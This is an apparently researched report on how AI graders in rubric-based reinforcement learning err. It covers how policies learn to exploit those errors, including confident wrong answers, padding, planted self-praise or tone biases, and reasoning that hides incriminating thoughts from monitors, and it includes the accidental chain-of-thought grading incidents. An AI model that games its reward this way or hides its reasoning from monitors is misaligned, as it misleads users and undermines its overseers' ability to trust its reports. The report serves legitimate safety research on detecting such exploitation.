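In 36.0% of cases the grader credited a criterion with several parts when the response satisfied only some of them. For example, it might credit "tells the user to call an emergency number and not to drive" when the response covers only the phone call. In 34.6% the grader treated something the response only implied as stated, as when response C in the chest-pain example alludes to warning signs without naming any. In the remaining 29.4% the grader accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

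The grading prompt included an instruction to return "met" only if every part of a criterion held (with an exception for lists of examples introduced by words like "such as"). Missing one of two required parts was still the most common fault, at 32.9%. An instruction to the grader evidently doesn't solve the problem, which is a good reason to split compound criteria when writing the rubric.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A stronger grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. If this also holds for even stronger graders, the panel's members probably make some of these mistakes too.

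### How far to trust the panel

Each panel member matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. That shows consistency, but models with similar training could agree on a wrong verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the models with medical and scientific experts on 100 prompts per field, with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each. The figures below are macro-F1 scores, which average performance on "met" and "not met".

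| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Panel, unanimous verdicts | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

The researchers report that the panel's agreement with human experts falls within the range of the experts' agreement with one another. But GPT-OSS-120B agrees with the experts as well as the panel members do. If that also held for the Qwen responses, experts would side with GPT-OSS-120B in about half of its disagreements with the panel, and some of its 4.8% false credit would actually be errors by the panel. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because it scores clearly below the others when compared with either the panel or the experts.

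The expert comparison used different rubrics and responses from older models, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so it is better evidence that the panel grades well in general than that it graded these responses accurately. When Mahmoud and colleagues later tracked errors during training, they counted a false credit only if all three panel members judged the criterion unmet. That rule gives a deliberately low estimate of false credits, unless all three share a bias against something the experts would accept.

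### Reliability beyond raw agreement

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software that applies measures from educational testing to AI graders. One is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the grader gave its verdicts at random, in the same proportions. If responses meet 30% of the medical criteria, as assumed above, kappa is about 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The grader that always answers "not met" has a kappa of zero.

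For criteria scored on a scale, the software computes a weighted kappa in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a score two steps off is penalized four times as much as a score one step off. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, the model matched the reference label in 87% of cases. On the four scaled criteria, it matched exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases but came within one step in 85% to 93%. Such a grader can still rank responses well. The model's overall scores were 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, but their rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81.

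The reference labels are also somewhat suspect because a language model generated them. A second round of annotation on 50 of the conversations agreed with them at an average kappa of only 0.69. In a separate run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68 against the same labels. A better grader might not score higher on this test.

The software can also measure how often two graders agree with each other, which doesn't require trusted verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from AI research assistants on 931 criteria and agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but only 14% to 15% of those about depth or about listing items. A developer can use this pattern to decide which criteria to rewrite or send to human experts.

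Autorubric also lets the grader answer that it cannot assess a criterion. The developer chooses whether to drop that criterion from the score, give zero, give partial credit, or treat it as a failure. Dropping it can inflate scores in training. Suppose the grader can't tell whether response C names the warning signs. Under the scoring formula from the chest-pain example, C gets 9 of 14 points (0.64) if the criterion receives zero, 9 of 11 (0.82) if it is dropped, and 12 of 14 (0.86) if it receives full credit. If the criterion is dropped, a policy could score nearly as high by being vague about the warning signs as by naming them.

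### Why errors that depend on style matter more

Suppose a response meets a criterion with probability p. Let FP be the probability that the grader gives credit when the response doesn't meet the criterion, and FN the probability that it withholds credit when the response does. (These are rates within each group, like the 53% calculated above, so they differ from the entries in the table.) The response earns credit either by meeting the criterion and having the grader notice, or by failing it and having the grader err:

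$$\text{expected credit} = (1-FN)\,p + FP\,(1-p) = FP + (1-FP-FN)\,p$$

If the error rates are the same for every response, FP adds the same amount to each and drops out of any comparison. The difference between two responses becomes

$$(1-FP-FN)\,(p_1-p_2)$$

With a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 3%, the grader preserves 92% of a real difference between responses. If responses meet 30% of criteria, the medical figures imply that GPT-OSS-120B preserves about 82%, GPT-4o-mini 63% and Qwen3-30B-A3B 44%. The better response still scores higher on average, as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, also cancels much of the shrinkage. The noise from grading errors remains, so when real differences are small, chance decides more of the comparisons and training needs more samples to learn the same thing.

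By this measure, GPT-5-mini is a better grader for medicine than GPT-OSS-20B because it preserves about 84% of a real difference, compared with 78% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5-mini gives more false credit, but it misses so little earned credit that it still comes out ahead. This conclusion holds only if the errors are uniform.

Now suppose the grader's false-credit rate is 5% for responses in a plain tone and 25% for responses in a confident tone, while its false-negative rate (FN) is 3% for both. The policy meets the criterion 40% of the time in either tone.

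| Tone | Calculation | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.4 | 0.418 |
| Confident | 0.25 + 0.72 × 0.4 | 0.538 |

Sounding confident raises expected credit by 0.12. The policy would have to raise p by 0.12/0.92, or 13 percentage points, to get the same increase in a plain tone. Changing tone is probably easier than learning enough medicine to do that, and the algorithm reinforces either change when it occurs.

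The confident tone can even make up for lower quality. A confident response that meets the criterion 23% of the time receives the same expected credit as a plain one that meets it 40% of the time. Once the policy has adopted the tone, real improvement also adds less credit. Raising p by 10 points adds 0.072 to the expected credit, compared with 0.092 in a plain tone.

More generally, if a feature changes the two error rates by ΔFP and ΔFN, it changes the expected credit by

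$$\Delta FP\,(1-p) - \Delta FN\,p$$

The confident tone therefore raises the reward most on the criteria the policy is worst at, adding 0.18 where the policy succeeds 10% of the time and 0.02 where it succeeds 90% of the time. Training can also reinforce a feature because the grader fails to give credit without it. If a grader misses correct statements in plain paragraphs but finds them in bullet points, training will favour bullet points, especially on criteria the policy usually meets.

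In the chest-pain group, one false credit for "names warning signs" raised response C's advantage from −0.29 to 0.37. If the other verdicts are right, C's average advantage is −0.26 with a plain tone and the 5% error rate. With a confident tone and a 25% rate, it is −0.13, so training discourages C about half as strongly. Above a rate of about 45%, training would encourage C on average, and the estimated rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B was 53%.

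An overall agreement figure can easily hide this kind of bias. If only a tenth of the sampled responses sound confident, the grader that favors confident-sounding responses agrees with the trusted verdicts 94.6% of the time, better than any candidate in the table. On the confident responses alone, it agrees 83.8% of the time, and training will produce more responses of that kind (a later section covers how errors grow during a run).

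To find the bias, a developer has to suspect the right feature and calculate the false-credit rate separately for responses with and without it. With 100 failed criteria in each group, the difference between rates of 5% and 25% is about four standard errors, which is easy to detect. The difference between 5% and 10% is only about 1.4 standard errors, so detecting it would take a much larger sample.

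A confident tone is a plausible cause of grader errors. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes testing its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to flag a severe issue. One hack the monitor did not detect reliably was a model stating a wrong answer confidently enough for a grader to accept it.

### Documented biases

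Developers worry about length more than any other feature of a response, because a longer response has more chances to satisfy a criterion and gives the grader more text to misread in the response's favor. On CHARM-100, Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the replies labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too verbose, so a penalty for padding would rarely take effect with this grader. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that their software does not specifically correct for a preference for long responses.

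Position bias is a grader's tendency to favour an option because of its place in a list, or a response because the grader reads it first. To counter this, Autorubric shuffles the options on a scale. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses in pairs, graded each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. Shuffling makes the error random, so it no longer consistently rewards one option, but it doesn't make any single verdict more accurate.

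The measured benefit of shuffling depends on the grader. Without shuffling, exact accuracy on CHARM-100 fell by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.4 for Gemini 3 Flash, but rose by 4.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's kappa was about zero even with shuffling, so its apparent improvement means little. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

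There is more direct evidence of own-family preference, where a grader favours models related to itself. In a test described in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic asked Claude models to score transcripts of AI agents from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour. It told the grader either that Claude had written the transcript or that another leading model had, but a model outside the test had written them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably higher scores when told the author was Claude, especially when also reminded that they were Claude themselves. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points.

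Removing the author's name would prevent the effect that Anthropic measured. It wouldn't help if a grader recognised its own family's style, which this experiment couldn't test for. Qwen3-30B-A3B's high false-credit rate might reflect such recognition, because the responses came from another Qwen model, but a careless grader would produce the same figures.

The research-assistant reports offer a small piece of evidence in the other direction. These are the average scores that the two graders gave to each system:

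| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader | Gemini 3 Flash as grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

Gemini 3 Flash gave Google's system a smaller lead over OpenAI's than Claude did, which is not what own-family preference would predict. But its generosity varied widely across systems. If it had given extra false credit at a constant rate, it would have raised the scores of Grok's reports the most, because they had the most unmet criteria. It raised them the least. Something in the reports seems to have affected one of the graders, but 65 questions without trusted verdicts aren't enough to determine which grader or what feature.

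Graders' verdicts also depend on the wording of their instructions and the examples in their prompts. On 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers, adding five graded examples to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong. On CHARM-100, removing the examples lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 2.1 points for Llama.

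A grader can assess all the criteria in one request or each criterion in a separate request. Autorubric uses separate requests so that the grader's assessment of one criterion doesn't influence its assessment of another. Mahmoud and colleagues tried both on their medical expert data, and agreement changed by less than 1.5 points. For strong graders on that kind of task, separate requests may not be worth the extra expense.

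The choice of model mattered more than any of these settings. On CHARM-100, with the same configuration, Gemini 3 Flash got 60.4% of labels exactly right, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Letting all three vote gave 57.1%, worse than Gemini alone.

### When more verdicts help

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much a rubric reduces grading noise. Suppose the grader's error on each criterion is random, averages zero, has variance τ² and is independent of its errors on the other criteria. The variance of the error in the total reward is then

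$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

where w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of criterion j. With equal weights, M<sub>eff</sub> is just the number of criteria. The chest-pain rubric has weights of 5, 3, 2 and 4 (taking the penalty's size), so M<sub>eff</sub> is 196/54, or 3.6. Its four criteria reduce random error almost as well as four equal ones would.

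As Bhattarai and colleagues point out, averaging doesn't remove systematic errors. If a grader gives undeserved credit for a confident tone on every criterion, a rubric with twenty criteria has the same bias as a rubric with one. Asking the same grader several times has the same limitation. On CHARM-100, repeated votes raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points.

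Using more computation to grade each answer can do more, though it may only trade one kind of error for another. Scale AI, which sells training data, built a system in which two models solve a problem themselves, debate if they disagree with each other or with the proposed answer, and leave the decision to a third. In the company's own 2025 tests, the system caught 82% of the wrong answers in its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. Averaged across the company's datasets, it also rejected correct answers more often, by 29 percentage points. If that average held for the most advanced dataset, false credit would fall by 59 points and missed credit would rise by 29, so the system would still separate right from wrong answers much better. The system checked whole answers rather than rubric criteria, and having several models debate every verdict would take a lot of computation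 in reinforcement learning.

### Giving the grader reference material

A grader can verify a claim more easily if it has the source. Bhattarai and colleagues turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions with rubrics. The grader, GPT-OSS-20B, received each question along with the passage it came from, so it could check technical claims without relying on its own memory. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, was given only the question and therefore couldn't earn credit by copying the passage.

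The trained policy earned 71.7% of the available reward on new questions. It also improved on four mathematics and science tests unrelated to the documents. Those tests have known answers, so the improvement can't just come from the policy learning what its grader rewards. The results don't show how much the hidden passages contributed, because a policy trained without them might also have improved.

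If the passage is hidden from the policy and a criterion asks for something that only the passage contains, the policy can earn credit only by guessing, and reinforcement learning would reward lucky guesses stated as fact. Bhattarai and colleagues required questions and rubrics to make sense without the passage, which reduces this risk. But a question can make sense and still be impossible to answer without the passage.

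### Keeping the policy's reasoning from the grader

Many current models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought, or CoT) before giving an answer. A grader that read it could notice a right answer reached by a wrong method. But developers also read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and a model can learn to make graded reasoning look good. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* gives the example of a model rewarded for reasoning that sounds aligned, which may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading the reasoning directly.

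Anthropic (2025) had a similar practice. In December 2025 it added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card confirming that it still did not train on the chain of thought. It then disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that, because of a technical error, reward code had access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and that this code included preference models in some cases. The affected tasks were operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

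Anthropic is uncertain how much this changed the final model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The company also disclosed that it had deliberately made an exception to its practice by using filters with access to earlier models' reasoning to select some of the supervised training data.

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research treats the error as evidence of a wider problem. It points to an earlier, separate error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, near the end of training. It also cites Claude Opus 4, where Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such exposure. Redwood argues that similar lapses could be disastrous with more capable models, because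 developers would be relying on safety tests that training had undermined without their noticing.

Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding a sample affected by the smaller error. Redwood also suggests a test that a developer can run on a large scale, which is to change only the reasoning in an episode and see whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, but admits that it is speculating about how Anthropic works.

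Redwood Research also credits Anthropic for disclosing the errors, and notes that the company's safety case for Mythos Preview did not depend much on readable reasoning. It doesn't consider these incidents typical of Anthropic's safety work. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward, but OpenAI has since reported that a new automated system found accidental grading in its own training. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of OpenAI's Instant and mini models. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well it could monitor them, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

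Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader may not be enough to protect it from the effects of training. Redwood guesses that accidentally exposing the chain of thought to graders isn't the main reason Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning there than OpenAI's do. Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which graders are supposed to see, and don't distinguish strongly between the chain of thought and the answer. Training that rewards a polished answer may therefore also teach the model to polish its private reasoning.

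## How training exploits grader errors and gaps in the rubric

The error rates in the previous section come from responses that the policy wrote before training. Training moves the responses in whatever direction raises the reward. That direction can be wrong because the grader gives false credit or because the rubric leaves out something that matters.

A better grader helps with grader errors but not with gaps in the rubric, so a developer needs to know which of the two training is exploiting. To find grader errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the training grader and the reference panel mark the same responses against the same rubrics. To find gaps in the rubrics, they had strong models compare responses from the trained and untrained policies, once with the rubric and once without it.

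### How false credit grows during training

The researchers trained the main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 scientific ones. For each set, they ran training once with their weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with their strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. All other training settings were the same.

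Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 held-out prompts in its subject. The researchers then looked at the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the credit is new, and J is 1 if the whole panel judges the criterion unmet. N and J are otherwise 0. Suppose the grader newly credits a chest-pain response for emergency help (5 points), warning signs (3) and possible causes (2), and the whole panel judges only the warning signs criterion unmet. The rate is 3/10, or 30%.

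| Subject | Weak grader, first to last checkpoint | Strong grader, range over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the newly credited points were for things the panel could not find in the response. This share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points when the researchers repeated the run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

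Some of this false credit is ordinary grader error that the policy hasn't learned to exploit. The policy writes a new response at every checkpoint, so a criterion can lose credit and regain it by chance. If responses meet about 30% of the medical criteria, the error rates given earlier imply that GPT-OSS-120B gives about 27 correct credits and 5 false ones in every 100 verdicts. A policy that never changed would then have an exploitation rate of roughly 15%, the bottom of the strong grader's range in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the strong grader's flat rate as reduced but continuing exploitation, though much of it may be ordinary error. The same calculation gives 31% for GPT-4o-mini, so ordinary error doesn't explain a rise to 65%.

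The rate can also rise because the policy runs out of real improvements, which leaves false credit as a larger share of new credit. This probably contributed, since the panel's score for the medical policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving. But the number of false credits also grew.

HealthBench has its own grader and rubrics, so it gives an outside check on the two medical runs. These are the scores, in percent, on a fixed set of 1,000 conversations:

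| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak grader, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost a quarter of its gain, but by their scores it lost about a fifth (1.5 of 7.8 points). The policy still ended well above its starting point, so the main problem was the 250 steps that made it slightly worse while the training reward kept rising. Each configuration had only one training run, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

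In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a larger decline with newer policies. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses every 20 steps. On HealthBench-Hard, a more difficult part of the benchmark, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, Claude's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

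Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either grader can't explain this, because it would shift a curve up or down without bending it. That argument holds only for a grader that is equally generous to every response. A bias for or against a particular style has more effect as the policy adopts that style. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks long answers too harshly, its score could fall for that reason alone. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule this out from the curves, and point instead to the template-like responses that the policy produced late in training.

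### The same errors, more often

Mahmoud and colleagues also tracked the three types of false credit described earlier (for part of a compound criterion, for an implied point, and for a related idea or topic). The share of each type barely changed during training.

In 21.1% of all cases, the grader checked only that the response was on the right topic. For example, a criterion might require the response to say that pain spreading to the jaw is a warning sign, and the grader might accept a paragraph on "symptoms to watch for" that never mentions the jaw. In another 16.6%, the response made the main point but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification.

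The stable proportions suggest that developers can check the untrained policy's responses to learn which kinds of error training will exploit, though not how much it will exploit them. The types are broad, however, so a new way of exploiting the grader could appear within one of them without changing that type's share.

### A strong grader and a less preferred answer

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, a panel of judge models using the rubric preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4%. Position bias probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the judges saw each pair in both orders.

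The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three models lowered the overall rating, by 0.74 to 1.39 points. The other three training runs showed the same pattern, though a stronger grader reduced the decline. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the science run with the strong grader, where the two policies came closest, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons.

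### Why the rubrics rewarded longer answers

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the medical rubrics focused much more on what to include than on what to avoid. They sorted 12,956 criteria from these rubrics into those a response meets by containing something (a fact, a disclaimer, a format) and those it meets by being accurate or leaving something out. The first group carried 90.2% of the weight and the second 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might be padded or subtly false.

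During the run, the share of "include" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can attach to almost any medical answer, increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

To see whether these changes go together, the researchers compared each prompt's responses at eight checkpoints with that prompt's average, which removes differences in difficulty between prompts. Responses that met more "include" criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect showed no correlation with the number of criteria met. So the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. The judges' instructions tied the factual-correctness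 rating to the number of errors, so a response three times as long would score lower even if its error rate were unchanged.

These correlations don't establish the cause, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Length and scores on the "include" criteria both rose over the run, and any two things that rise together will be correlated in this kind of analysis. Scores on the "avoid" criteria barely changed, so it isn't surprising that they didn't correlate with length.

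An experiment that changes the reward is better evidence. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7B policy on rubrics from the same collection with two different rewards. One was the usual weighted share of criteria met. The other also depended on precision, the share of the response's sentences that were both necessary and correct. GPT-5.4, using Mahmoud and colleagues' judging prompt, preferred the policy trained on the usual reward to the untrained one in 10.6% of medical comparisons. Adding precision to the reward raised this to 68.0%, and the policy still met about as many criteria.

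This is evidence that the missing penalty for padding and errors caused much of the reversal. It is weaker evidence that the answers became better for users, because the new reward and the judging prompt use roughly the same criteria. However, Ryu and colleagues report that the advantage remained under a different judging prompt.

How the reward combines criteria may matter as much as what the criteria cover. Under the formula used throughout, a chest-pain response that lists warning signs and causes and avoids false reassurance, but never tells the user to get help, earns 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 points. Response C, which gives only the emergency advice, also earns 9. A policy can therefore make up for omitting the most important advice with easier material, even though the rubric includes that advice.

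*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this explanation with Qwen3-4B. Training with a reward that added up medical criteria raised the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the benchmark's consensus criteria, also written by physicians, which assess whether the response makes the right decision for the user. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, including one that required the response not to bury the referral in text.

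The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the training reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, which is no more than the change from an ordinary paraphrase. So the incentive to add material could be seen before any training.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of the lost score. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. Adding up the criteria separately was therefore one cause of the loss, and length by itself was not the main one, at least as measured by the consensus criteria. Most of the loss remained after the regrouping, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed.

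### Are judges without a rubric a fair standard?

The judges that Mahmoud and colleagues call rubric-free didn't see the criteria used in training, but their prompt included a general rubric that favoured short answers. They had to rate completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety before giving an overall score, and conciseness and relevance both count against extra material. They also had to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, an instruction that nearly describes the fault the researchers suspected.

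The choice of judge can also determine the result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models judged responses from the trained and untrained policies against each other without a rubric. The table shows the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained policy's response.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
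| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

In science, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions, so a developer who used only one would get a result that depended more on the judge than on the policy. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained policy, so rubric training doesn't make answers worse in every subject.

The case is strongest in medicine, where both judges preferred the untrained policy and the physicians' consensus criteria also favored it, although a language model applied them. Even there, the size of the loss is uncertain. On HealthBench conversations, the judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues preferred the untrained policy on only 57% of the prompts where they and the rubric-based judges each picked a winner. Overall quality fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the RubricHub prompts. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight (22.5%) to what a response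 should avoid, but its prompts are also different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on single criteria, but not on which of two whole responses is better. Having doctors or patients compare whole responses would settle more than using another panel of models.

### Planting a known bias in the grader

It is hard to tell when exploitation begins in an ordinary run, because the grader has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of each response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL in which the researchers choose the bias themselves. One grader scores the response against the rubric. A second copy of the same model looks only for a chosen habit, and the reward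 is

$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

where the bonus is 1 if the response shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't. The rubric score runs from 0 to 1, so the habit is worth half of the whole quality scale. That is a large bias, but it lets the researchers track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

Wang and colleagues planted four biases, each of which gave a bonus for one habit: using particular words or phrases, a warm or well-wishing tone, self-praise, or a rigid three-part format. They tested each bias with Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instructions with checkable requirements. They counted exploitation as having begun once the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the habit appeared in a substantial share of the top-scoring responses. To decide when this happened, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds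 and took the training step that came up most often. By this definition, the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

| Dataset and planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Detection agent's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 1.02 | 75 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 0.91 | 86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 1.09 | 132 |
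| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 0.86 | 383 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 482 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. It divides the odds of finding the habit in a good response (a rubric score above 0.5) by the odds of finding it in a poorer one. Self-praise was rarer in good responses, so as the policy learned to answer well, it also learned not to praise itself, and it discovered the bonus for self-praise late. A warm closing was about as common in good responses as in poorer ones, and the policy discovered the bonus for it within 68 steps.

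Within each dataset, a lower odds ratio always went with a later onset. But each dataset had only three runs, and chance alone would produce a perfect ordering in both about once in 36 tries. The pattern also doesn't hold across datasets. When the researchers set the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, the format habit on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word habit on HealthBench but took far longer to appear. How common a habit is may matter too. Two runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, showed no exploitation, and Wang and colleagues suggest this was because the policy so rarely produced the habit by accident.

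Once discovered, a habit seems to have spread faster the more easily the policy could produce it. When the researchers directly asked Qwen3-4B for each habit, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with words, tone and self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. On HealthBench, the favoured words went from 20% to 60% of responses in 18 steps. On VerInstruct, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus had almost no effect on that speed.

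The policy also scored lower with these habits than it would have without them. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised its benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with the word bias and 43.2 with the tone bias, and it fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bias. The self-praise bias also took the longest to appear on HealthBench, so a developer who stopped checking after the first few hundred steps would have missed the most damaging bias.

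### Finding the onset from training logs

Wang and colleagues knew when the habit began, so they could test whether an AI agent could find the onset from the kind of log an ordinary developer has. Their agent, RHDA, sees the prompts, rubrics, responses and total rewards at each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, guesses what habit has appeared, counts how often the habit occurs at steps in between, and then narrows the range of steps where it could have begun.

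The more accurate of the new agent's two versions used Qwen3.5-plus and was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs, 82 of them in the gradual format run. Depending on the thresholds, that run's onset could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443, so the agent's estimate of 383 is reasonable. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model behind it. A simpler monitor, which read sampled responses and reasoning one step at a time without comparing steps, missed three of the six runs completely. Giving it the rewards as well didn't help. Each search by the new agent cost about five cents.

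The agent was better at finding when the behavior changed than at identifying what had changed. On the HealthBench run with planted words, it placed the onset within five steps and noticed the repeated phrase "feel free", but labelled the problem as growing length. A developer who acted on that label might add a length penalty and leave the real bias in place. The reported test also used only the six runs in which exploitation occurred, so it didn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms on healthy runs. Each planted bias left a visible pattern in the text, such as a repeated phrase or layout, which makes it easier to find than confident errors that differ from one answer to the next.

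## Detecting and reducing exploitation during a run

By default, a developer watching a training run sees the average reward, which rises whether or not the responses improve. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training grader's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, so a developer who used the reward to decide when to stop would have trained to the end every time. With the weak grader, the reference panel's score had peaked well before that.

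### Signals to watch

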